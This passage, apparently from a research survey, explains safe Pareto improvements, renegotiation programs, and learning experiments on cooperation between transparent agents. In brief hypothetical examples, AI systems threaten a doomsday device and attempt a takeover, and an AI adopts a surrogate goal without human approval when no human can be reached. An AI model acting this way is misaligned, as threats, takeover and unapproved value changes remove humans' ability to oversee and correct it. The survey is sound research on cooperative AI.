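If the 6 goes back to 5, every outcome except the crash has a total of 6 and payments can't help. The players can still sell a contract to someone outside the game. The contract pays its holder the difference between the highest total and the total of the outcome the players reach in the token game. A crash has a total of −18, so the contract pays 24 after a token crash and nothing otherwise. After a token crash, both players actually swerve, get 3 each, and pay the holder 12 each, which leaves them with −9 each, as before. They share the sale price whatever happens, so any positive price makes this an SPI.

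If the buyer expects each player to dare with probability 1/6, as in the symmetric equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 16/3 to 6, the game's maximum. In general, the players' expected total reaches the game's maximum if a buyer pays the contract's full expected value and the players behave as the buyer expects.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this kind of SPI almost always exists if some buyer thinks every outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions is possible, and will pay something for any contract with positive expected value. The exception is a game in which all the surviving outcomes have the same total payoff and none of the removed outcomes has a higher one. The players receive money first and pay out if things go badly, the reverse of buying insurance. Two groups with separate disputes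 could also swap contracts, so that nobody would have to estimate probabilities.

### How often the methods work

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, with every payoff drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each method, they looked for the SPI with the largest expected gain in the players' total payoff, assuming that all outcomes that remain after dominated actions are removed are equally likely. They left out outside contracts, which their theorems already cover. "Changed goals" in the table is the earlier method of Oesterheld and Conitzer. "Duplicate actions" lets delegates treat copies of the same action as different moves. The gains are averages over all games.

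| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both players can gain | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Changed goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Changed goals, with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.048 |
| Changed goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
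| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |

Token games with payments do far better than the rest on the first measure, but in 71% of the games where they offer an SPI, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to refuse such an SPI but little motive to put effort into it. If both players must gain, token games with payments do only slightly better than changed goals with payments.

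The results were similar when the payoffs came from a normal distribution. SPIs were 11% to 54% more common, depending on the method, if players were also assumed to avoid actions dominated by a mixture of other actions. These figures help compare the methods, but they don't show how often real disputes allow an SPI, because random payoffs seldom resemble those in a territorial dispute or a threat.

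Payments also make the players' conflicts over which SPI to choose more frequent and more serious. With token games and payments, their favourite SPIs conflict in 8.4% of all games, compared with 0.2% for changed goals alone. In those conflicts, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets on average 9% of the most they could have gained, compared with 46% for changed goals.

### Enforcement, money and outsiders

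Making a breach visible to everyone deters players only if the breach has consequences. If Column concedes in return for a payment of 3, Row could refuse to pay. A deposit would prevent that, but a token clash is harder to enforce. When the lottery in Chicken with Concede calls for a real crash, both players would rather swerve, and nobody else has a reason to stop them. If they expect to excuse each other from the crash, a token clash is no longer worth −2 to them, and each has more reason to announce "dare". The commitment must therefore bind them even when both want to abandon it, whereas the parties to an ordinary contract can usually cancel it by agreement. An outside contract has an advantage here, because its holder is owed 24 and will insist on being paid. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a talk by Sauerberg, raises the possibility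 that advanced AI systems will have new ways to make and enforce agreements.

The players must also treat the token game as they would have treated the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledged that labels and context can affect play, and writing "dare" on a piece of paper is very different from driving at another car. The random-game experiments don't test this assumption, because a computer calculated which SPIs exist and nobody played the games. Players might also demand more because they expect an SPI to make any conflict less harmful, a risk that the Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying.

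For payments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility to each other without loss and never run out of money. This is reasonable for two companies arguing over a modest sum, but less so when the conflict would be ruinous. In the example with the outside contract, each player must be able to pay 12 after a token crash, although neither can win more than 5 by daring.

Another difficulty is that the outside buyer profits from a token clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the buyer has no other contact with the players, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price doesn't change the players' expectations of each other. An escrow account could hide the price until the game is over. Keeping the buyer away from the players is harder, because the contract is worth most to someone who can provoke a clash, so that person would tend to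 bid the most in an auction.

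## Renegotiation, and whether each party would agree to it

An SPI leaves nobody worse off if everyone adopts it, but each party decides for itself whether to adopt it. A party may fear that others will bargain harder against someone who has agreed to make conflict milder. The parties may also insist on different SPIs, which is the selection problem. Even without these worries, it isn't obvious that an SPI is a party's best commitment.

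### The justification gap

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare an SPI with one default, in which each principal tells its delegate to play the original game as well as it can. An instruction can be better for a principal than that default and still be worse than some third instruction. Oesterheld later called this the justification gap. For the owner of the thieving robot, the third instruction was to work honestly on project 2.

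One of Oesterheld's suggestions, which DiGiovanni quotes, is to split the decision into stages. A principal first decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only afterwards on any other commitments. The first decision then involves only a comparison between having the surrogate goal and not having it.

Kovařík also objected that people who expect an SPI may behave differently long before any conflict begins. In his example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan and demand a share of the goods. By default, the caravan gives in. Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed, so fewer goods get trampled and nobody gets hurt. The merchant chooses the caravan's orders in advance, and the bandits' leader decides whether to adopt the SPI. The merchant's payoff is listed first.

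| | Bandits come armed | Bandits adopt the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan has orders to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan has orders to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the caravan's orders are, the bandits do better by adopting the SPI. The merchant can work this out, and so orders the caravan to resist, which is now safe. The bandits end up with −1, although they would have had 3 if nobody had thought of the SPI. If their leader could visibly refuse the SPI beforehand, the merchant would order the caravan to give in.

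Both sides can lose in this way. Suppose the bandits are instead rangers who keep the forest free of monsters, and either side can walk away. Rangers who expect resistance do better by leaving, which gives them 1. Without rangers, the merchant would lose 1 by sending a caravan, and so stays home and gets 0. Each side got 3 before. In each version, the caravan treats the unarmed party exactly as it would have treated an armed one, as the SPI requires, and the harm comes from the orders the caravan received earlier.

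### How optimists miss a meeting

DiGiovanni and colleagues study the problem using program games. Each player has probabilistic beliefs about which program the other will submit, and maximises expected payoff. The players have no single default program, so an SPI has to work for whichever programs they start with.

The main example is the Scheduling Game, in which two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot.

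| | Column picks slot 1 | Column picks slot 2 | Column picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Column might submit a stubborn program, "always slot 2", or a flexible one. The flexible program picks slot 1 if Row's program reads "always slot 1", and otherwise picks slot 2. Suppose Row thinks Column's program is flexible with probability p and stubborn otherwise. By submitting "always slot 1", Row averages 3p. If Row submits any other text, both of Column's programs pick slot 2, so Row gets at most 1. Row therefore does best by submitting "always slot 1" if p is above 1/3.

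If Column is equally optimistic about Row, both submit stubborn programs and get 0, although both would prefer to meet in any of the three slots. Being able to make conditional commitments doesn't prevent this. Row would like a program that is stubborn towards the flexible program and gives way to the stubborn one, but the flexible program yields only to the exact text "always slot 1", and a program with that text never gives way.

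This outcome is a subjective equilibrium, meaning each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong, as they are here. Assuming a program equilibrium would have ruled out the clash, because each player would then be responding to the program the other actually submitted.

### A program that renegotiates

A renegotiation program contains two parts. One is a default program, which can be anything the player would otherwise have submitted. The other is a renegotiation function, which assigns to each outcome of the base game an outcome at least as good for both players, and for at least one outcome makes someone strictly better off. The program then runs as follows:

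1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default program against it and play the resulting action.
2. If it is, work out the outcome that the two default programs would produce against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome.
4. If both functions give the same result, play one's own part of it.
5. If they differ, play one's own part of the default outcome.

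Suppose both defaults in the Scheduling Game are stubborn, and both functions replace any mismatch with a meeting in slot 3. The defaults would produce a mismatch, but both functions replace it with the same meeting, so each player gets 1. If Column's function replaced mismatches with a meeting in slot 2 instead, the functions would return different outcomes and both players would still get 0.

The improved outcome needn't be peaceful. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands, but if the demands clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices, so the systems still fight but cause less destruction.

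To show when a player would want to submit a renegotiation program, DiGiovanni and colleagues compare any ordinary program with a renegotiation program that has it as its default. The new program does what the old one would have done unless the other side renegotiates to the same outcome, in which case the result is at least as good as the default. The player therefore never loses by switching, provided they are certain that renegotiation won't be punished, meaning that the other side won't treat the new program worse than the old one when no renegotiation takes place. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who is otherwise indifferent chooses to renegotiate, since that leaves more chances to coordinate.

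### Offering a set of outcomes

Requiring the players to name exactly the same improvement is demanding, and it reproduces the selection problem. The second version of the program lets each player name a set of acceptable improvements on the default outcome. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play the default outcome.

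Suppose the players in the Scheduling Game can also hold joint lotteries over the slots, so that payoffs between those in the table are possible. Row can offer every outcome that gives Column at most 1, including Row's favourite, (3, 1). If Column is willing to accept anything, the best outcome in the overlap is (3, 1). If Column offers only outcomes that give Row at most 1, the best outcome in the overlap is (1, 1). Offering a set therefore lets Row keep the chance of getting 3 and still avoid the clash.

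Each set must also be able to depend on the other player's program. Suppose that against one version of Column, Row's current set would lead to an outcome worth 2 to Row and 0.8 to Column. If Row adds (1, 1) to the set, the rule may pick (1, 1) instead, because neither outcome is better for both players, and Row would get 1 less. Against another version of Column, adding (1, 1) might be the only way to avoid a clash, so Row wants to include it only against that second version.

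The players must share the rule that picks from the overlap, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to disagree over which rule to use. The players can get the result of one rule under any other rule by shrinking their sets to that single outcome. Choosing a rule is therefore like choosing a programming language. The players could still fail to choose the same one, just as two CliqueBots can fail to have exactly the same text, but neither player loses bargaining power by accepting the other's suggestion.

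### The Pareto meet minimum

How much can players secure this way without first agreeing on a fair deal? The answer is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), which gives each player the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome. If E is the set of efficient outcomes,

PMM = (minimum of u₁ over E, minimum of u₂ over E).

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1), (1, 3) and the lotteries between them. The lowest payoff among these is 1 for both Row and Column, so the PMM is (1, 1), the same payoffs as meeting in slot 3.

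In the Chicken game introduced at the start, the efficient outcomes are (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), so the PMM is 0.5 each. Two drivers who would have crashed each get what they would have had by swerving alone. The guarantee is modest, since it ensures only that nobody does worse than by giving the other side everything it wanted. *Update for readers*, a plain-language account of the result, describes two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where failure to agree means a war in which each loses 50 on average. A country's worst efficient outcome is to get none of the territory, so the PMM is 0 each, which is a poor bargain for both but better than the war.

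The name comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied players who talk before a game. He showed that they get at least the PMM if they know each other's strategies, but may get less if their beliefs are mistaken. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a joint procedure that also secures the PMM when everyone uses it, but he did not prove that each player would want to join.

### Why a player would guarantee it

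DiGiovanni and colleagues give that missing proof, under assumptions about what the players believe. If some player gets less than their PMM payoff in a subjective equilibrium, each player can extend their program so that the extended programs are also a subjective equilibrium, with the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least their PMM payoff. The result holds for any number of players.

The extension adds certain outcomes to a player's set. Let a be the outcome that Row's present program would reach against a given opponent. Row adds every outcome b for which

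u_Column(b) = max(PMM_Column, u_Column(a)),
u_Row(b) ≥ max(PMM_Row, u_Row(a)).

Row offers to raise Column's payoff as far as the PMM, but no further, and accepts any gain for itself. If their present programs would clash in the Scheduling Game, Row adds all outcomes worth exactly 1 to Column and between 1 and 3 to Row. Column adds all outcomes worth exactly 1 to Row and between 1 and 3 to Column. The only outcome they both add is (1, 1).

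The proof starts with Row alone and considers any program that Row thinks Column might submit. If Column's set contains none of the outcomes that Row has added, the result stays the same. If it contains some, they are all at least as good as a for both players. The rule that picks an outcome from the overlap must also satisfy transitivity, which means that such additions never lead it to pick an outcome that is worse for either player. Row's payoff therefore can't fall, whichever of these programs Column submits, and the same reasoning applies to Column.

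If both players have extended their programs, everyone gets at least the PMM. The two sets of added outcomes always have a member in common that gives everyone at least that much, so the programs move to such an outcome if someone would otherwise get less.

As before, the proof shows only that extending a program doesn't hurt, and players have to break ties in favour of larger sets. But the theorem allows very general defaults. Row's default can already include another SPI, or a set that heavily favours Row, and Row still has no reason to leave out the extension. This partly closes the justification gap, because any alternative a player might prefer can itself serve as the default. It does so only for programs that can read each other and for players with the right beliefs.

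### Why the guarantee stops there

Row could be more generous and add (2, 2), which would be better for both than (1, 1). But if Column had been willing to accept (3, 1), it could now drop that outcome from its set and get 2 instead of 1, while Row's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Row avoids creating this incentive if it offers Column no more than Column would get by conceding completely.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher guarantee is possible under their assumptions. Suppose each player is nearly certain that the other will settle for almost nothing. Row expects Column to accept any outcome that leaves Row with up to 2.99, and so offers outcomes that give Column at most 1.01. A more generous offer would only risk a worse result for Row. Column believes the same about Row and makes the matching offer. The best outcome included in both offers is then (1.01, 1.01), although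 both players could have had 2.

More rounds of renegotiation don't change this, even if every round has to improve on the one before. The players can improve by tiny steps and still finish just above the PMM, each waiting for a concession that the other was never going to make. The optimism that caused the original clash remains, but the most each player can now lose from it is the difference between a favourable deal and complete surrender.

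### Punishing the player who offers a fallback

The case that each party would agree to renegotiation depends mostly on the belief that the other side won't punish an extended program. The original argument for this belief was that Column has nothing to gain from punishing Row, since Row has added no outcome that is better for Column and worse for Row than the one they would have reached anyway. Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in this argument, and *Update for readers* and DiGiovanni both acknowledge it. The flaw is that Row extends the offer to anyone who uses a set-valued renegotiation program, however aggressively they bargain.

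In the Scheduling Game, suppose Row's original program accepts only (3, 1). If Column refuses that outcome, both get 0, so Column has a reason to accept it and take 1. Once Row has extended the program, Column can refuse (3, 1), offer only outcomes that give Row at most 1, and fall back on (1, 1). Row's payoff then falls from 3 to 1, while Column still gets 1. Column therefore loses nothing by refusing, and it would have gained if Row had turned out to be more accommodating.

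The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but Row now has less reason to hold the belief it requires. The proposed repair is for Row to offer the fallback only if Column's set is no more restrictive than it would have been without the offer, so that Column would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but still needs a formal check, and *Update for readers* calls the repair promising without much confidence that it works. Until someone proves the repaired version, the result is best read as a strong sketch of why renegotiation could be in each party's interest.

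A conditional offer also works only on opponents who read its conditions. Some agents may avoid reading a rival's program closely because they fear that detailed knowledge would make them give in, a motive familiar from commitment races. Such an agent might check only whether its rival uses SPIs at all and demand more from every rival that does, so Row's conditions would not deter it.

### Moving first, and proving what one would have done

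The theorem assumes that the players choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but wants to check this more precisely, because a player who can broadcast a commitment first may be able to influence the others' choices. Kovařík's bandit example illustrates the risk, since the bandits' best move was to visibly refuse the SPI in advance. In some settings, a first mover's willingness to renegotiate could also reveal private information, such as that it expects to do badly in a fight. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

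Players must also be able to verify counterfactual behaviour. Row needs to know both what Column's program does and what it would have done if Row hadn't agreed to renegotiate. Otherwise Column could secretly demand more from anyone who offers a fallback. Row can check this by reading the code if Column's program is short, but not if it is a large neural network.

A surrogate goal might make the check easier, because if a principal gives an AI system such a goal and delegates the bargaining to it entirely, the other side might need to verify only the change of goal. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question. A goal can be hard to verify too, as in the earlier example of a parliament that secretly rewards its commission differently. Renegotiation has the advantage of applying only to the bargaining at hand, so the agent's goals can stay the same everywhere else.

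### Demands that count on a soft landing

The proofs take the default programs as given. Kovařík's objection is about how the players choose those defaults. In the earlier division of 100, demanding 60 instead of accepting 40 paid only if the chance of a clash was below 1/3. The PMM of that game is 40 each. If a clash leads to the PMM instead of to nothing, a system that demands 60 averages

60(1 − p) + 40p = 60 − 20p,

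where p is the chance of a clash. This is never less than the 40 it would get by accepting, so it may as well demand 60 however likely a clash is. Economists call this moral hazard, and a well-insured driver who takes more risks is the usual example. A party that foresees it may refuse to take part in an SPI unless taking part doesn't encourage the other side to demand more.

DiGiovanni proposes two precise versions of that condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart wouldn't take part.

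An agent can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource from everyone, whether or not they renegotiate. It chose 60% because it expected most counterparts to renegotiate, and it would have demanded 50% if it had known that its current counterpart wouldn't. If this counterpart demands 50%, the two demands clash, although an agent unaware of SPIs would have reached an even split. Kovařík's merchant behaves similarly. The caravan has orders to resist whatever the bandits do, but the merchant would have ordered it to give in if the bandits had been certain to come armed.

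When the players choose simultaneously, renegotiation programs automatically satisfy participation independence, because the default program sets the demands and was chosen without knowing whether the other side would renegotiate. In the setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence and the beliefs about punishment are together enough for each player to prefer the SPI.

The case for also requiring foreknowledge independence is less settled. Some researchers consider the condition important, but DiGiovanni admits that the precise argument for it is unclear. It is appealing in practice because it ensures that giving an AI system an SPI can't make conflict more likely with systems that don't use one. But it is much harder to satisfy. Oesterheld points out that someone who plans to hand over their resources in 20 years to an AI system with a surrogate goal may make many decisions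 differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI systems. A counterpart would have to check all those decisions, and the person making them may not notice the influence.

### Closing off the option by accident

The order of decisions therefore matters. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands already cares about the threats it will face when it sets them, so it has a reason to keep them moderate. If it sets its demands first, knowing that later threats will target the surrogate goal instead of what it now values, it has less reason to moderate them. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

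DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but is not overwhelmingly confident, because earlier systems or their developers might remove the incentive or the ability to do so. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war had wiped out humanity, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached would keep the option open at little risk.

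The Center on Long-Term Risk also plans to collect such scenarios into a checklist for developers. It hopes to delegate some of the theoretical work to AI research assistants, but DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial context.

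## Trained and evolving agents that see each other

People wrote the programs described so far, but a neural network gets its policy from training. It therefore also matters whether training can find a conditionally cooperative policy and whether further training preserves it. In the experiments below, self-interested learners seldom found such a policy unaided. They did much better when researchers supplied part of the solution, such as a way to anticipate the other learner's next update.

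### Two learners that simulate each other

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) gave two reinforcement-learning agents policies modelled on the ε-grounded FairBot. Each policy consists of four probabilities: that it simulates its opponent, and that it cooperates when it doesn't simulate, when the simulated opponent cooperates, and when the simulated opponent defects. Every policy must have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting without simulating, so the chain of simulations always ends. The ε-grounded FairBot is one setting of these four probabilities, so the agents could in principle learn it. They repeatedly play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, adjusting their probabilities after each game.

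The simplest learner, which Hutter calls naive, moves its numbers in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, as if the opponent's were fixed. Two naive learners end up always defecting, even if they start close to FairBot, with the first three probabilities at about 95% and the last at about 5%. In that case they cooperate a great deal at first, but cooperation starts to decline after a few hundred updates.

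If both learners have the starting values, each cooperates only about 66% of the time, because an accidental defection in one simulation provokes defections in the runs above it. Row then averages 23.1. If Row instead always cooperates, Column cooperates 95% of the time and Row averages 28.5. Each learner therefore drifts towards unconditional cooperation. But once Row's cooperation no longer depends on what Column does, Column gains by defecting.

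Hutter then tried two existing algorithms that take the opponent's learning into account. Let θ be Row's parameters and φ Column's, and let V_R and V_C be their expected payoffs. A naive Row tries to increase V_R(θ, φ). Under LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), Row tries to increase

V_R(θ, φ + η∇V_C(θ, φ)),

where ∇V_C is the direction in φ that raises Column's payoff fastest. This is Row's payoff after Column has taken a learning step of size η. Since that step depends on θ, Row's update takes account of what its policy will teach Column, and unconditional cooperation teaches Column to defect. The other algorithm, SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), limits the attempt to influence the opponent so that learning settles more reliably.

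Mutual cooperation was almost certain after 1,000 updates when η was about three times the real step size. The learners behaved like naive ones and defected when η was very small. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* cites Hutter as showing that transparent learners do not converge to cooperation, but this is true only of the naive learners.

Owners who choose η for their learners have little reason to keep raising it in this game. A value of 3 was close to the best response to every opposing value Hutter tried, and two LOLA learners that both used it averaged 29.8, compared with 30 for full cooperation.

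### Learning to go straight

The results were worse in Chicken. In Hutter's version, the drivers get 30 each if both swerve and −30 each if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. When two naive learners play, one learns to go straight and the other learns to swerve, and small differences in where they start determine which one goes straight.

When learners account for their opponent's learning, this becomes a contest. A LOLA learner with η = 3 averaged 33, while its opponent with η = 1 averaged 9.8. With SOS, the learner with the lower η got nothing. Gradient steps led the winning SOS learner to stop simulating and always go straight, the same strategy as the driver who visibly fixes the steering wheel. Its opponent was left to learn to swerve.

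Both learners can try this at once. The original versions of LOLA and SOS approximate the formulas Hutter used. With these approximations and a large η, each learner updated as if the other was about to give way, so both kept going straight. This resembles a commitment race, although the cause is a bad prediction of the other's response rather than haste.

### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

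Full transparency is awkward for neural networks. If two networks read each other's weights, at least one needs an input as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets each policy see only one number, a possibly noisy measure of how much the two policies differ.

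In the main example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, so the possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each player submits a policy with a threshold, and the policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

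If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers hers by a small amount Δ. Column's policy now sees an extra difference of Δ, so it defects with probability Δ. Row's policy sees the same extra difference and also has a lower threshold, so it defects with probability 2Δ. Row gains 1 when her own policy defects and loses 3 when Column's does, for a net change of

2Δ − 3Δ = −Δ.

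Lowering the threshold doesn't pay, and raising it would only make the policies less alike.

The result depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator brings an extra 2. Row would gain about 4Δ and lose about 3Δ, so full cooperation is unstable. By the same calculation, the players can sustain a common threshold of up to 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time.

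Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium, even if measures can take only the values 0 and 1. These measures can be contrived, and some support lopsided outcomes. A second theorem shows that, under more natural conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The measure must treat the players alike and be lowest for exact copies, and a player must be able to look as different as possible while playing any strategy. Each action must also add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does.

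The last condition excludes Chicken. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give an example in which two players who cooperate must also play a game like Chicken. Similarity gets them to cooperate, but several efficient equilibria remain, some better for one player and some for the other.

### How much noise matters

Cooperation depends more on the shape of the noise than on its amount. In the threshold example, doubling the random numbers has no effect if the players also double their thresholds. If cooperating gives the other player only 2 and the noise has a single most likely value, both thresholds in equilibrium are equal and no higher than that value. With normally distributed noise, the policies therefore cooperate at most half the time. Noise with no upper limit always rules out full cooperation, because only a policy that ignores the measurement would cooperate every time.

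Deliberate tampering is a different problem. Suppose a constant defector can make the other policy see a difference of zero with probability q. In the original example, the defector then averages 1 + 3q, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if q is above 2/3.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) builds a similarity score into the definition of equilibrium. A score of 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. In some games, a score above 1/2 or 2/3 makes full cooperation the only equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. Two language-model agents would need the same base model, instructions and surrounding software to have a perfect score, but the guarantees hold approximately for near-perfect scores.

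### Teaching networks to recognise their own kind

To test whether networks can learn such policies, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder. In their version, an action is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One fixed function counts as cooperating and another as defecting, and the payoffs depend on how close each player's function is to these two. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Each network receives a noisy measure of how much its outputs differ from the other network's on random inputs.

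The networks take turns training, each improving its payoff while the other stays fixed. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar opponents is the best reply to a copy of itself. But the best reply to an opponent that doesn't yet respond to similarity is to defect, so neither network gains by adopting that policy first.

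The remedy was to pretrain each network separately to do well against two opponents, an exact copy of itself and a randomly generated network. This taught each network to cooperate when the measured difference was low and to defect more as it grew. When the pretrained networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, in line with the second theorem.

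The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly lost some of that cooperation once they trained against each other. Random networks also poorly represent opponents trained to defect, so a pretrained network may cooperate with opponents that are too different from it. LOLA could also produce similarity-based cooperation, but less reliably.

### How strongly must one policy depend on the other?

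Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculate how strongly policies must respond to each other before selfish learning leads to cooperation. In their simplest model, each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5, and Row cooperates with probability

p_R = σ(θ_R + γθ_C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Column's probability p_C has the same form with the roles reversed. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The coupling γ sets how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. When γ = 0, neither player can see the other.

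Take the usual Prisoner's Dilemma and start both numbers at 0, so that each player cooperates half the time. The slope of σ at 0 is 1/4, so a small increase δ in Row's number raises p_R by δ/4 and p_C by γδ/4. Cooperating costs Row 2 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, or 1.5 on average. Column's cooperation is worth 3 to Row if Row cooperates and 4 if Row defects, or 3.5 on average. Row's payoff therefore changes by

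(−1.5 + 3.5γ)δ/4,

which is positive when γ is above 3/7. Below that value, selfish learners who start near the middle move towards defection, and above it they move towards cooperation. In simulations of four games, cooperation switched on close to the predicted values, which included 1/7 for a version of Chicken.

The threshold rises as the players cooperate more. If both cooperate with probability p, the general formula of Todorov and colleagues gives a threshold of (1 + p)/(4 − p). With γ = 1/2, players who start with equal probabilities of cooperating stop gaining from further cooperation at p = 2/3. The similarity game with these payoffs has the same limit, because there too a change in Row's policy affected Column's behaviour half as much as Row's own.

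Learning can also lead to a point that isn't an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, suppose both players have reached the maximum of 5 and cooperate almost all the time. Small reductions don't help Row, but dropping to about −4.6 would raise Row's payoff from 3 to nearly 4, because Row would cooperate only 25% of the time while Column still cooperated 86% of the time. With γ = 1.5, no such deviation helps, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

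In this model neither player can switch the coupling off. Todorov and colleagues relax this by using a small neural network with parameters that set how strongly it responds to each player's number. The same threshold then applies to the ratio between the response to the other player's number and the response to the player's own. When the players learned these responses along with the other parameters, they reached high payoffs if the ratio started at 1.5. If both responses started at zero, they did not reliably find cooperation, although the network was capable of it. The networks of Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues had the same difficulty without pretraining.

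### Selection when agents know only part of the truth

Evolutionary game theory keeps policies fixed and changes how common they are. In replicator dynamics, a program meets random members of a population, and its share x_i grows or shrinks at the rate

x_i × (its average payoff − the population's average payoff).

Duclaux and colleagues, whose proof system settled what DupocBot does against CupodBot, used these dynamics to study how much programs need to know about each other. Each program in their model receives a signal, which is a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which they call its caution. If the signal makes DupocBot and DefectBot equally likely, a program that would cooperate only with DupocBot cooperates when α is 0.5 and defects when α is 0.8. Even DupocBot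 loses its guarantee against exploitation in this model, because the signal may point to the wrong programs.

Information about another player's program helps only if it reveals something about how the program will act in the game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the base game. For example, a player who sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs can't deter defection on other inputs.

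The eight programs in their experiments are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that simulate their opponents. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. Under full transparency, there are three groups of equilibria. Players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. In the third, they mix programs, both cooperate 11/18 of the time, and average 1.5 each. Every simulated population reached full cooperation. In some only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a simulator called TitForTatBot. These three always cooperate with each other, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others. DefectBot could invade a population made up only of CooperateBots.

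Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency, the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. With one kind of signal, programs were harder to tell apart when their behavior was more similar, and with the other, when their code was more similar. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
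|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a caution of 0.8, the threshold for behaviour was 0.48, and every equilibrium at 0.47 was full defection. Every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Below it, populations defected, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. Where such cooperation would be collusion, this is a reason to control what agents can learn about each other.

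The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on the open question about proof length, and these figures assume that DupocBot doesn't find the proofs it needs. If it does, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation under full transparency. High partial transparency still favours cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The populations contained only programs that the researchers had put there, so no new exploiter could appear.

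### Learning what to promise

Agents can also learn to use a commitment device, so they don't need to read each other's policies. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, a joint plan binds only if every agent accepts it. Each agent learns what action to propose for itself, when to accept the joint plan, and how to act if any agent declines. A commitment covers only the agent's action in the current situation.

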